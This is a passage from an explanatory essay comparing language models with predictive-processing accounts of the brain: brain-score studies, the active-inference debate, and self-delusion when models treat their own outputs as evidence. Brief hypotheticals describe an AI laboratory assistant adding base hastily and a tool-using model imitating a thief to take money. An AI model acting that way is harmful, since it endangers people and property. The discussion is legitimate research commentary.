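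Their objection also applies to the studies that looked for predictions directly. One sentence in the podcast starts "our story begins deep in the", and GPT-2 guessed "ocean" when the next word was "rainforest". Even if a listener's brain represented only the words so far, its activity might resemble "ocean" more than "rainforest", because those words are more closely associated with "ocean". Goldstein and colleagues removed information about the immediately preceding word and could still predict activity before the next one, but this doesn't remove the influence of the rest of the context. I think brains probably do predict upcoming words, since people can guess so many of them, but these recordings don't show that prediction is what the language system is for.

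### Holding prediction constant

A more direct approach is to see whether brain scores can change when next-word prediction does not. Merlin and Toneva (2022), in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, used fMRI recordings from eight people who read a chapter of *Harry Potter* one word at a time. They compared ordinary versions of GPT-2 with versions trained further on other parts of the same chapter. They also scrambled the word order in each model's input text. Scrambling keeps the individual words but removes the difference between "Harry throws the broom" and "The broom throws Harry".

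They chose the amount of extra training so that scrambling damaged next-word prediction by about the same amount in both versions. Suppose scrambling then lowers the ordinary version's brain score by 0.03 and the other version's by 0.05. The extra 0.02 must come from something such as how words combine, because the individual words have not changed and the damage to next-word prediction was about the same.

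A difference of this kind remained in two language areas, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, in all three sizes of GPT-2 that Merlin and Toneva tested. Statistical significance was hard to reach because there were only eight readers and they varied a great deal. The subtraction also relies on brain scores rising linearly with next-word prediction, which is only roughly true. The result is suggestive, but Merlin and Toneva point out that it does not show whether training on next-word prediction matters, since all their models had that training.

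Other studies support the same conclusion. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies. In one of them, training models to summarise stories improved their brain scores without making them better at predicting words. In another, models trained on 100 million words fitted brain activity nearly as well as models trained on billions, although the latter predicted text better.

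Some of the fit does not depend on a training objective. Schrimpf and colleagues also tested untrained networks with random weights, and the largest GPT-2 still reached about 51% of the noise ceiling on average across the three datasets. Training raised scores by 53% on average across models, but much of the fit must come from the architecture and the words.

### Better predictors can be less like people

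People tend to read a word more slowly when it is harder to predict, so a model's surprisal can predict reading times. For years, better language models gave better predictions. Schrimpf and colleagues saw a similar trend using activations instead of surprisal. In data from 179 people reading stories, models that predicted the next word better also fitted reading times better (r = 0.67).

The trend reversed with larger models. According to *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025), researchers first saw this in 2022, when the larger versions of GPT-2 predicted words better but reading times worse. The paper reports the same reversal for fMRI data. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (2025) rules out one explanation, that the larger models had seen the test passages in training.

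The leading explanation is that large models predict rare words better than human readers do. Suppose a reader gives a rare word a probability of 1 in 8,000, while a model that has read vastly more text gives it 1 in 60. The word's surprisal is about 13 bits for the reader but only about 6 for the model, so the model's surprisal predicts a shorter pause than the reader makes. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) reports that larger models also tend to underestimate reading times for names and overestimate them for function words such as "the". *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) found the best fit to reading times with models that behave like n-gram models, which predict a word from only the few words before it.

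It is less clear whether larger models' activations fit brain activity better. Several studies in López-Cardona and colleagues' review found that they do. But larger models produce more numbers per word, which gives the linear formula more inputs for fitting the data. *Vectors from Larger Language Models* (2025) controlled for this and found that larger models fitted both reading times and fMRI data worse.

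A person and a language model could still share the objective of predicting the next word. Their predictions for rare words might differ only because the person has read far less and remembers less of it. But the reversal refutes the general rule behind the original argument, that a model becomes more like a person as its predictions improve.

### How much survives stricter controls?

Brain activity and the features of a story both change slowly, so they can correlate even if the brain is not processing those features. In *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, Jia (2026) tested for this with three sets of recordings from people following natural speech or films. One control shifted a model's activations in time so that they no longer lined up with the words that produced them. Another replaced the activations with random numbers that changed equally slowly. A model had to beat both simple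 features of the stimulus and the best of these controls, then pass three further tests.

Of 414 comparisons, 196 beat the simple features, but none also beat the best control. All 146 final results failed the test. The test can detect a real effect, since an artificial signal that Jia planted in the data passed it. In one dataset, brain activity from one recording session also passed when tested for similarity to activity from another session.

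This result is a good reason to distrust brain scores reported without such controls, but it does not show that language models and brains have nothing in common. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation even before the controls, so the models did unusually badly on these data. Jia limits the conclusion to the recordings and model features analyzed.

In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used fMRI from 49 English, 35 Mandarin and 28 French speakers who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language. They tested each formula for predicting brain activity on a whole scanning run left out of the fitting, so that neighbouring moments would not be split between the fitting and test data. Multilingual BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on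 both sides, predicted activity in many of the same areas in all three languages. Its scores were low, averaging no more than 0.038 in any of the large brain networks they examined, and they compared those scores with zero instead of with controls like Jia's.

Yang and colleagues then looked for signs of a shared computation and found few. If a transformer's layers corresponded to stages of processing in the brain, early layers should fit sensory areas best and later layers should fit higher areas, but no such pattern appeared consistently. FastText, which gives each word the same representation in every sentence, fitted the brain as well as BERT or better. Context still helped in 46 of 416 brain regions, where BERT's last layer explained activity that its input layer did not. But the comparison may underestimate the role of context, because BERT received only one sentence at a time and the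 story is simple.

The layers' brain scores also did not follow their prediction performance or their intrinsic dimensionality, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which a layer's activity varies. Cheng and Antonello had found that brain scores correlated closely with intrinsic dimensionality in other models (0.85 to 0.96), so the feature account does not yet have an agreed measure of which features matter.

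### Weaker responses to expected input

Many researchers have also treated a weaker brain response to expected input as a sign of predictive coding, because error units in that theory respond less when a prediction is right. In an experiment by Pierre Gagnepain and colleagues, people learned invented words such as "formubo", which starts like "formula". The next day, part of the auditory cortex responded less to the ending of "formubo" than to the ending of an unfamiliar word such as "formuty".

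Luthra, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Does signal reduction imply predictive coding in models of spoken word recognition?*, ran a similar experiment on TRACE, a 1986 computer model of speech recognition. TRACE has units for speech sounds and for words. Active words strengthen the sounds they contain, and competing units suppress one another. TRACE has no error units, and its feedback strengthens expected sounds instead of cancelling them, so if anything, one would expect it to respond more to expected input.

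TRACE's total activity was lower for expected input. When it received "part" followed by the expected "ly", a single word soon dominated. When an unexpected "k" followed, other words that fitted the new sound, such as "carpet", also became weakly active, which raised the total and sent more feedback to the sound units. After the researchers added an invented word to TRACE's vocabulary, the word's ending also produced less activity, as it had in people who had learned "formubo". Before the point where the words diverged, however, learning the new word slightly increased the feedback, whereas an error signal should have fallen.

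Less competition between interpretations can therefore weaken the response to expected input, even when no prediction is subtracted from that input. Luthra and colleagues leave open the possibility that TRACE does the equivalent of predictive coding in a different form. They suggest that a better test would examine the information in the activity, since an error signal should specify how the input differed from the prediction.

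One principle that Goldstein and colleagues say brains and language models share is that both compare their predictions with the next word to produce a surprise signal. The same problem applies here, because a stronger brain response to surprising words could come from competition instead.

### Representations, objective or algorithm?

The evidence best supports a modest claim, that language models and brains have some representations in common. Many groups have found, in several languages, that a linear formula can predict brain activity from a model's activations. But much of the shared information may be about the meanings of individual words, and Jia's results show that researchers need better controls to establish how much of any particular prediction score is real.

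Brains and language models may share a learning objective, but this is unproven. People can predict upcoming words, and their guesses resemble a language model's. But the brain could predict words as one part of understanding speech without having learned language mainly by reducing prediction error. Brain scores cannot settle this, because useful features produce the same correlations with brain activity regardless of the objective that led a system to learn them.

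The evidence for a shared algorithm is weakest, because an encoding model compares the results of a computation, not the steps behind them. In the earlier food example, iterative and amortised inference ended at the same belief, so an encoding model that used only the final beliefs would give both the same brain score. With fMRI, even recording the intermediate steps would help little, because each image covers about five words of speech and would blur any settling within a word. To find predictive coding in the brain's language system, researchers would need to identify separate prediction and error signals, then show that changing the prediction changes the error, as Rao and Ballard did in their simulated visual cortex.

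## Are pretrained models passive predictors or unusual active inference agents?

Both sides of this debate accept that a language model is a passive predictor during pretraining. They disagree about the finished model. Some researchers think a system that learned without acting lacks something essential to understanding. Others think the model acts whenever someone uses it, and that it mainly lacks a fast way to learn from the results. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an action, but some of it leads to different predictions about behaviour.

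### Why pretraining does not reward influence

In pretraining, the next input comes from a fixed corpus, regardless of what the model outputs. Kulveit, who argues for seeing language models as active inference systems, told Filan that this stage is a "strange edge case" of active inference, in which the system receives inputs but does not act.

A forecaster whose outputs affect the world has two ways to lower its loss:

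change in loss = effect of predicting the same data differently + effect of changing the data

Suppose a program forecasts what share of an office's drink orders will be tea, and the staff follow the forecast. When it forecasts 60%, 60% of the orders are tea, and its average surprisal is 0.673 nats. If it forecast 90%, 90% of the orders would be tea, and its average surprisal would fall to 0.325 nats because the orders themselves would be more predictable.

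Gradient descent on a record of past orders cannot find this improvement, because 60% of the recorded orders are tea whatever the forecast. A forecast of 90% has an average surprisal of 0.984 nats on that record, so training pushes the forecast back towards 60%. Pretraining likewise calculates the first effect in the formula, and the second is zero because the model's predictions do not change the corpus.

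Training rewards a model for preparing for later predictions. Attention lets later positions use what the network computed at earlier ones, so backpropagation can strengthen an earlier computation that helped predict a later word. But training can't reward the model for choosing an earlier word that makes later ones easier to predict, because the training text has already been written by someone else.

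This argument is about what training rewards. A finished model can still affect the world, and training later models on text that earlier ones influenced could change what training rewards.

### What organisms learn by acting

In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024), including Andy Clark and Karl Friston, argue that passive training leaves out the source of genuine understanding. An animal's generative model must capture how its actions will change what it senses, and the animal uses the model to control those changes. Each action also tests the model, because the predicted sensations may not occur.

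Clark (2024), in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind*, uses his cat to illustrate the argument. He usually sees the cat and his furniture together, but neither causes the other to appear. Treading on the cat's tail, however, causes wailing and scratching. An animal that has to choose its actions needs to distinguish correlation from causation.

Observation alone may not reveal that difference. Suppose a barometer reads low on half of all days, and it rains on exactly those days. In one model, the low needle causes the rain, while in another, low air pressure causes both. The two models assign the same probability to every recorded day, so they have the same surprisal and observation can't distinguish them. If someone pushes the needle down on a day of high pressure, the first model predicts rain and the second predicts none.

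According to Clark, text gives a language model only a "verbal fossil trail" of such interventions. He compares the model to someone who owns a huge library of past experiments but cannot run a new one.

In *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to robots. They define a world model as a set of hidden states and a rule for how those states change depending on the agent's actions. A child handles things that break before learning the word "fragile", so the word attaches to an existing world model. Many robot systems instead start from a language model and then add vision and movement. Pezzulo and colleagues call this training passive because people select the data instead of letting the learner gather it.

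Their argument contains two separate claims. The first is that acting teaches a learner about causes, and researchers can test this. The second is that things matter to an animal because it has needs, and that this is part of meaning. Clark gives hunger and thirst as examples, since an animal that fails to anticipate them may die. A language model could know every relevant fact about food and still lack this part of meaning, so no test of its knowledge could show whether it has it.

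### Can a model inherit what others learned by acting?

A passive learner can learn about causes if its data include other people's interventions. In the barometer example, a single sentence such as "I pushed the needle down and it stayed sunny" would favour the second model. Ordinary text contains many such reports, including laboratory results, recipes that went wrong and accounts of how someone fixed a program.

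Text can also teach a method for finding causes. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) found that a system can learn how to experiment from passive data alone, then apply the method once it can act, whereas *Generating meaning* treats intervention as essential. Explanations in the data helped. According to the 2023 paper, active training would probably still produce more robust strategies.

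*Can LLMs Acquire Human-Like World Models?* (2026) makes a broader case for inheritance. It accepts that building a world model requires an embodied agent that interacts with its surroundings, but argues that once the model exists, another system could acquire part of it, much as people learn about places they have never visited. Language models would then be grounded indirectly, through text written by people whose own knowledge came from the world. The paper calls this grounding imperfect and does not claim that it amounts to genuine understanding.

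The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. It infers that language models and people have similar world models because they behave similarly, but different internal processes can produce the same answers. It cites a test in which language models predicted the results of neuroscience studies with an average accuracy of 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for human experts. The models had learned something useful about neuroscience, but scoring so much higher than the experts is poor evidence of thinking like them. The paper also cites Centaur, a language model that predicts people's choices in psychology experiments. Its developers fine-tuned it on more than 10 million such choices, so its behaviour would resemble people's whether or not its world model did.

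Animals inherit part of their grounding too. Grid cells, which help an animal keep track of its position, can show their typical activity before the animal has ever navigated. The nervous system of the tiny worm *C. elegans* runs through patterns for crawling forwards, reversing and turning even when researchers hold the worm still. Pezzulo and colleagues present both as systems that evolution has largely set up in advance, but stress that action then aligns the grid cells with the real world. An individual animal therefore doesn't have to build its whole world model from its own actions, although its ancestors had to survive in the world that the model describes.

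The 2026 paper by Pezzulo and colleagues is more cautious than *Generating meaning*. It accepts that active and passive learning might produce similar representations of some things, such as space, and that nobody yet knows which biological features are essential.

Testing a causal model requires intervention, but not a physical body. A program that changes one line of code and runs the tests has intervened on something outside itself. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and has to work out which figure on the screens is them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but waving a hand would work faster. A program could do the equivalent by switching a light on and off.

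Researchers who think needs are part of grounding would ask for more than this, but they would not always require biology. A proposal described by UCLA Health would give AI systems "internal embodiment", meaning persistent signals that track internal states, such as uncertainty and processing load, and constrain what the system does. These signals would not have to copy those of a human body.

### Is producing text a kind of action?

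*Predictive Minds*, by Kulveit and colleagues, was partly a reply to *Generating meaning*, which had appeared online before it was printed. Kulveit and colleagues use Markov blankets to argue that language models and organisms differ mostly in degree.

A Markov blanket is a set of states that separates a system from its surroundings. Anyone who knows the state of the blanket can learn nothing more about the inside by looking outside:

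p(inside, outside | blanket) = p(inside | blanket) × p(outside | blanket)

If a person in a sealed room communicates only by passing notes under the door, the street outside can affect the person's thoughts only through incoming notes, and those thoughts can affect the street only through outgoing notes. In active inference, the incoming notes would be sensory states and the outgoing notes would be active states, which together form a Markov blanket. *From Artificial Intelligence to Active Inference* (2025) puts the generative model that does the inferring inside the blanket, and the things it makes inferences about outside. Markov blankets began as a purely statistical idea, and *A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* calls them "Friston blankets" when they serve as an agent's boundary.

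For a language model in use, the internal states are the network's activity, the sensory states are the tokens in its context, and the active states are the tokens it produces. Kulveit and colleagues list several ways those tokens change the world. People post them online, carry out plans a model wrote, or pick up ideas from it, and other software uses its output. Some of the results end up in text that a later model receives as input.

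In the interview with Filan, Kulveit uses muscles to argue that perception and action differ by degree. If a muscle couldn't contract and only reported its position, the brain would predict that position as it would any other sensation. If the muscle then gained a slight ability to move, and the brain predicted a contraction of 0.75 while the muscle was at 0.6, the muscle would contract a little to reduce the difference. The muscle would gradually change from a sense organ into an organ of action, with hardly any change to the machinery behind it.

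The muscle is an imperfect analogy for a language model. A muscle moves because a prediction and a measurement disagree, and it stops when they agree. When a language model writes, its next token has no prior mismatch to reduce. The muscle example shows that action can come in degrees, but not that sampling a token is a small degree of action.

In a different objection, Filan argues that generating text already closes the loop, since each token a model produces becomes part of its next input. Kulveit agrees that this is true while the model is running, but notes that the results do not change the weights. He compares this to a short-term memory that is never stored. The output also returns without passing through the world, so it adds no new information about the world, though a model may still treat it as evidence.

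| Situation | Source of the next input | Can outputs change it? | What lasts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | A fixed corpus | No | Changes to the weights, but none due to the model's influence |
| Writing text | Mostly the model's own tokens | Yes, directly | Ordinarily nothing beyond the context |
| Agent with tools and memory | Its own tokens and the tools' results | Yes, partly through the world | Saved notes and changes to the outside world |
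| Animal | Its body and surroundings | Yes | Learning in the brain and changes to the outside world |

### How much should count as an action?

Counting every output that has an effect as an action would make far too many things agents. A printed bus timetable predicts when buses will arrive, and it helps those predictions come true because drivers try to keep to it. It is not an agent, even if the company bases next year's timetable on records of this year's journeys, which the current timetable influenced.

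Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by considering how tight the loop is as well as whether it exists. A loop is tighter when the results return sooner, when each new version keeps more of the previous one's weights, and when the system's own interactions make up more of its training data. By these measures, a timetable scores very low and an animal very high. These measures make the classification more informative, but they still describe only the channel between output and input, not whether the system uses it.

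A better test is to change what an output leads to, let the system observe the change, and see whether it chooses differently. Suppose a command that used to save a file now deletes it. A language-model agent that sees this happen and switches to another command is choosing partly by consequences. A timetable also affects what people do, but it would list the same times even if those effects changed. The test can therefore distinguish a system that chooses outputs for their effects from one whose outputs merely have effects, though it doesn't show what the agent is trying to achieve.

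The free-energy principle can't provide this test. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston writes that if something has a Markov blanket, one can describe the activity inside it as inference under a generative model. He compares this to an astronomer treating the moon as a sphere, which can be exactly right for describing its orbit even though someone landing there would need to know about the craters.

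If a language model has a Markov blanket, this reasoning would let us describe it as performing inference. That is compatible with Friston's position in *Generating meaning*, because a system can be described this way without understanding anything. We also learn little about language models in particular from such a description. In a comment on *AI and Agency*, a video interview with Friston, Wolfgang Stegemann reports that Friston treats the principle as a mathematical truth rather than a hypothesis that could be false. Stegemann considers this a fatal flaw. Even if he is wrong about that, we can't use a principle that no observation could contradict to determine which systems are agents.

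Some of the confusion comes from the term "active inference", which, according to the forum post *The two conceptions of Active Inference*, people use for both an architecture for intelligent systems and a theory of agency. A language model lacks the architecture, since nobody built it to hold explicit beliefs about hidden states and choose among plans by their expected free energy, but one could still use the theory to describe it. Two people can therefore disagree about whether a language model "does active inference" while agreeing on every fact about it.

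### Can a model imitate an agent without being one?

On the simulator view, a base model is better understood as something that produces characters than as a character itself. The laws of physics govern both rocks and animals, but the laws are not animals and don't want anything. Similarly, a base model can continue a story about a miser and then one about a saint without being greedy or generous. *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* quotes janus, the pseudonymous writer who proposed this view, describing GPT as something that plays roles without anyone behind the mask.

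The simulator view fits pretraining well, because a corpus contains text by people with incompatible goals and the model has to predict all of it. Kulveit told Filan that an active inference system without built-in preferences would explore a little, then try to make its environment more predictable. If the simulator view is right, a pretrained model should not behave this way.

Suppose after "She opened the", half the texts in the corpus continue with "door" and half with "book". The sentence after "door" is usually routine, with an average surprisal of 1 nat, while the sentence after "book" averages 5 nats. A perfect simulator writes "door" half the time, so the next sentence averages 3 nats. A system that chose words to make its future input predictable would always write "door" and lower that average to 1 nat.

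Pretraining favours the simulator's behaviour. A model that wrote "door" more than half the time would have to give it a probability above 0.5, which would raise its loss on the corpus. A real base model might still drift towards repetitive text because of errors in its predictions, so a preference for "door" would be evidence of steering only if such errors couldn't explain it.

If one defends the active inference reading by saying that the model prefers whatever the corpus makes probable, the two views imply identical behaviour, and "preference" becomes another name for the model's distribution. Writing "door" half the time, for example, would satisfy the model's preferences perfectly. Brette found the same problem with calling a goal a prediction.

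Kulveit objects to relying on the simulator view for safety, though he does not think it is wrong about base models. He expects a pure predictor to become more like an agent once its outputs feed back into its training. The simulator view also gives little reassurance about models connected to tools, because a model that imitates a thief and has access to a bank account can take the money whether or not theft is its own goal.

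### Where do an agent's goals come from?

Other critics think even a tight loop would not be enough. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, take an enactivist approach, which grounds mind in how living things maintain themselves. They apply three conditions for agency and illustrate them with a bacterium swimming towards sugar.

First, an agent has to produce and maintain itself, as the bacterium does by building its own membrane. Second, its goals have to come from what keeps it going, which is why sugar is good for the bacterium and poison is bad. Third, it has to be the main source of its interaction with its surroundings. Barandiaran and Almendros point out that a hospital patient may benefit from everything a nurse does without acting.

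Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the first two conditions, because people build and maintain the models and choose the loss functions that train them. Their verdict on the third is more mixed. A language model runs only when prompted, but tools, planning and external memory let it shape more of what happens next. They compare a model without these additions to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims.

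These conditions capture a real difference between language models and living things, but whether a system meets the first two is a poor guide to what it can do. A machine could run a factory for years, respond to every breakdown and still fail both, because its owners maintain it and set its targets. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that, under a different theory that treats the mind as information processing, it is hard to deny that language models are agents. They disagree with that theory mainly about what agency is.

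Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, describes a more practical problem about goals, a "grounded-agency gap" in which current AI systems can't form, revise and pursue objectives by themselves as circumstances change. In Wen's example, an AI laboratory assistant is told to finish an enzyme test efficiently. When the sample turns acidic, the assistant quickly adds a strong base, which could splash someone or ruin the enzymes. Its instructions didn't cover these dangers.

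Wen argues that an active inference agent would measure the acidity first and then add the base carefully, because it prefers not to spill chemicals and seeks information when it is uncertain. Wen proposes using a language model as the world model inside such an agent. But somebody has to give the agent its preference against spills, just as they could have added a penalty for spills to the original instructions. Active inference may handle uncertainty better, but Wen's example doesn't show that it removes the need for people to specify what matters.

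On Wen's account, a system can also have a closed loop without having independent goals. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so its moves changed its later inputs and the results changed its weights. By the standards of *Predictive Minds*, that is a very tight loop. Wen still calls it "simulated agency" because the rules of chess fixed the objective in advance.

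### Which disagreements remain?

Some premises of the original debate no longer hold for language-model agents. In January 2024, Clark wrote that text-predicting AIs could not, in practice, intervene on the world, and so could not test their own world models. An agent that edits a program, runs it and reads the error message does both. Late in 2023, Kulveit and colleagues wrote that language models mostly could not perceive the effects of their actions, and that developers trained new generations only about once a year. Agents now see many effects within seconds, and developers release new models far more often, though a new release may not involve new pretraining.

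Memory weakens the contrast further, because an agent can write down that a command failed and read the note in a later session, even though its weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning with tools weakens the contrast even more, because it rewards outputs for their effects, which pretraining never does.

Barandiaran and Almendros also argued that language models never detect their own mistakes unless prompted, and that small errors would build up when no human was there to catch them. If each step of a task has a 98% chance of success and errors are never corrected, all fifty steps of a fifty-step task succeed only about 36% of the time. Reasoning models can now find and correct some of their mistakes unprompted, and agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This removes much of the practical objection, but it doesn't refute the claim that a real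 agent must maintain itself.

Other parts of the passive picture still hold. Pezzulo and colleagues note that any interactive stage of training is typically much shorter than pretraining. Kulveit suspects that the order of the stages matters, and told Filan that a system that first learns only by observing may later struggle to learn about causes properly. He called this speculative, and the results on passive learning of causal strategies give some reason to doubt it.

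An experiment could test his suspicion by having two identical models learn about an unfamiliar piece of software. One would choose its own commands, while the other would train on a complete record of those commands and their results. Both would then have to fix faults that neither had seen. If the first model did better, choosing its own commands must have taught it something that the second could not learn from the same information. If they did equally well, it would be hard to maintain that learning about causes requires acting for oneself, although a defender of *Generating meaning* could still hold that neither model understood what it was doing.

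## What goes wrong when a predictor treats its own output as evidence?

A predictor that treats its own output as evidence can become certain of something it only guessed. In pretraining, every word in the context comes from a writer who may have known things the text does not mention, so each word is a clue to what the writer knew. When the model writes a word itself, it has no such hidden knowledge, but a network that has only learned to predict will use the word as the same kind of clue. This can happen whether or not writing text counts as acting. Post-trained models respond differently to their own text than to other text, and they can sometimes detect when someone else wrote part of it. But experiments have not yet shown that they give their own guesses no weight as evidence.

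### Two boxes and an expert

In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) call this error self-delusion and explain it with a game. One of two boxes contains a prize and the other contains a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert always knows which box has the prize and opens it. A model learns from recordings of many rounds, which show only the box the expert opened and what was inside.

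The model predicts these recordings as well as anyone could. Before the expert acts, it gives each box a probability of 1/2 of being opened. Once the expert opens box 1, it predicts the prize with certainty, and it is always right. If θ is the box with the prize and a is the box opened, Bayes' rule gives

p(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0) = 1

The 1 and the 0 are the probabilities that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is there and when it is not.

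Now suppose the model has to play. It imitates the expert by sampling a box from its own prediction, which amounts to tossing a coin, and gets box 1. If the model adds this choice to its context and predicts what comes next, it repeats the calculation above and again gives the prize a probability of 1. It would have done the same with box 2. But half the time it will find the frog, and its surprisal will then be infinite because it gave that outcome a probability of zero.

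The calculation goes wrong because the choice no longer depends on where the prize is. A coin picks box 1 with probability 1/2 in either case, so the correct calculation is

p(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2

The notation do(a) marks the action as an intervention, meaning that something outside the recorded process set its value. The choice leaves the belief about the boxes at 1/2, so the probability of finding the prize is also 1/2:

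p(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2

Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, explain the same distinction with a lawn sprinkler. A running sprinkler is evidence about the season, because people water their lawns more in some seasons than in others. But someone who turns the sprinkler on learns nothing about the season from seeing it run.

### Why failure may not correct the error

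Opening the box reveals the truth immediately. When outcomes are noisier, the error can survive many of them. After an action a and an outcome o, these are the two ways to update a belief about θ:

Choice as evidence: p(θ | a, o) = p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a) / Σ p(θ′) × p(a | θ′) × p(o | θ′, a)

Choice as intervention: p(θ | do(a), o) = p(θ) × p(o | θ, a) / Σ p(θ′) × p(o | θ′, a)

Each sum runs over all possible values of θ. The only difference is that the first formula includes p(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have made this choice.

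Ortega and colleagues compared the two with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best. Suppose it happens to start with machine 3:

| Probability that machine 3 is the best | Choice as evidence | Choice as intervention |
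|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After choosing machine 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| If it then pays out | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| If it then fails to pay out | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the first column, the model assigns machine 3 a higher probability after a failure than it did at the start. Choosing the machine multiplies its odds relative to any other machine by 6, while a failure divides them by 3. Each failed attempt therefore doubles the odds and each payout multiplies them by 18, so the probability rises whenever the model chooses machine 3, whatever the result.

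Ortega and colleagues ran each method three times for 20 rounds. When the model treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of these, it chose machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only five times. When the model treated its choices as interventions, it tried more machines early on and picked the best one in at least eight of the last ten rounds of every run. Six runs are too few to prove much, but the results match what the formulas predict.

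### When the problem disappears

Self-delusion requires a hidden confounder, a factor that influenced both the expert's action and the outcome but that the model can't observe. If a label showed which box held the prize, the model's choice would provide no further evidence about the prize's location, and the two formulas would agree. They also nearly agree if the rest of the context reveals the hidden fact, which Ortega and colleagues expect in many practical tasks.

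Whether a text predictor goes wrong in this way depends on what information the original writers used. Someone multiplying two numbers uses only the numbers, which are in the prompt. Someone stating who wrote a research paper relies on memory or looks it up. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the second case as an example. A model that doesn't know who wrote a paper guesses "Maxwell", and then has to continue a text that names Maxwell as the author.

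Suppose a model has four equally likely candidates for an author and names Maxwell, and that people who name an author in this kind of text are right 95% of the time. If the model treats its guess as evidence, the probability of Maxwell rises from 25% to 95%. If it treats the guess as an intervention, the probability stays at 25%. In the first case, the model might go on to describe Maxwell's other work and career, so one wrong guess would lead to several more errors.

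This example is an illustration, not a measurement, and such behaviour has another possible explanation. Writers rarely contradict themselves within a paragraph, so a good predictor of text would keep naming Maxwell even if its internal states represented the name as probably wrong. A model that sticks to a wrong answer may be imitating consistent writing rather than misjudging the evidence. Getting better at predicting the same text would fix neither problem, although a model that had learned who wrote the paper would not need to guess.

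### Training a model on its own choices

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method with two kinds of error signal. For observations, the model predicts what comes next and training penalises the surprisal of the actual outcome, as in pretraining. They call this factual teaching.

The model learns about actions through counterfactual teaching. It predicts the expert's action, then samples its own. The expert, who knows the hidden fact, reveals what they would have done, and training penalises the surprisal of that answer. But the game continues from the model's action, not the expert's. In the box game, the model would open a box at random and find the frog half the time, so it would learn to predict the prize with probability 1/2 after its own choice.

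This requires an expert who is available throughout training. Recordings of an expert are not enough. If the model opens box 2 and the recorded expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what the model would have found. Another recording of the expert opening box 2 would not help, because the prize was in a different place that time. Ortega and colleagues described learning from recordings alone as an open problem. Pretraining text is a collection of recordings in this sense.

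Douglas and colleagues tested a simpler remedy that needs no expert after the first stage of training. A small transformer learned to open a padlock with 15 switches by predicting the moves of experts who knew the code. The first ten switches had the same correct settings in every game, but the correct settings for the last five varied from game to game, so the model could only guess them. Because the experts never needed a second attempt, the model learned to expect the padlock to open after its own guesses too.

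The researchers measured the delusion as the KL divergence between the model's prediction of whether the padlock would open and the true probabilities. Further training on the model's own games, labelled with the actual outcomes, reduced it from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's accuracy at finding the code hardly changed, going from 16.3% to 17.1%. The extra training made the model's predictions about its own guesses much more realistic without supplying the missing part of the code.

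Reinforcement learning also trains a language model on its own responses. Douglas and colleagues suggest that it may therefore reduce self-delusion in the same way, but their experiments used only small games.

### How nervous systems mark their own movements

An animal also has to separate the effects of its own actions from other events. A touch on the arm might come from its own limb or from something else. According to *A primer on corollary discharges*, nervous systems do this with signals called efference copies or corollary discharges, which travel from motor areas to sensory areas. These signals carry information about the sensations a movement should cause. Even nematodes and crickets have them, mainly to filter out sensations and inhibit reflexes, so a system does not need to reflect on itself to mark its own actions.

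*Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* describes the standard account, in which the brain uses a copy of the movement plan to predict the resulting touch, compares the prediction with the actual touch, and weakens the sensation if they match. Ortega and colleagues compare their treatment of actions to this mechanism, which may explain why people can't tickle themselves.

Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021) point out in *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch* that a touch from another person still tickles even when one knows it is coming. Similarly, a token may be easy for a language model to predict whether the model or somebody else wrote it, so low surprisal is not a reliable sign that the model wrote the token.

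Researchers disagree about how the brain dampens self-produced sensations and how precise its predictions have to be, though both sides accept that it treats these sensations differently from others. In *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression*, people felt less ticklish when they touched themselves while someone else was tickling them. Under the standard account, the outside touch should disrupt the match between predicted and actual touch and feel ticklish, so the paper favours a more general inhibition of touch during self-touch. *Regression to the mean explains perception of action consequences* reports that other findings also challenge the standard account.

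Some active inference models don't use efference copies. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares agents that have access to their past moves with action-unaware agents, which have to infer those moves from their observations. For example, an action-unaware agent that observes its position shift to the right infers that it has been following a plan to move right. The action-unaware agents performed about as well as the others on two navigation tasks.

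Neither kind of agent should make the mistake in the box game. In their generative models, the probability of a plan does not depend on the starting state, so a plan to open box 1 carries no information about where the prize is. A base language model, by contrast, learned from text in which the choice of words depended on what the writer knew. Its context contains every token it has written, but nothing there identifies which tokens are its own.

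### Do role markers identify a model's own words?

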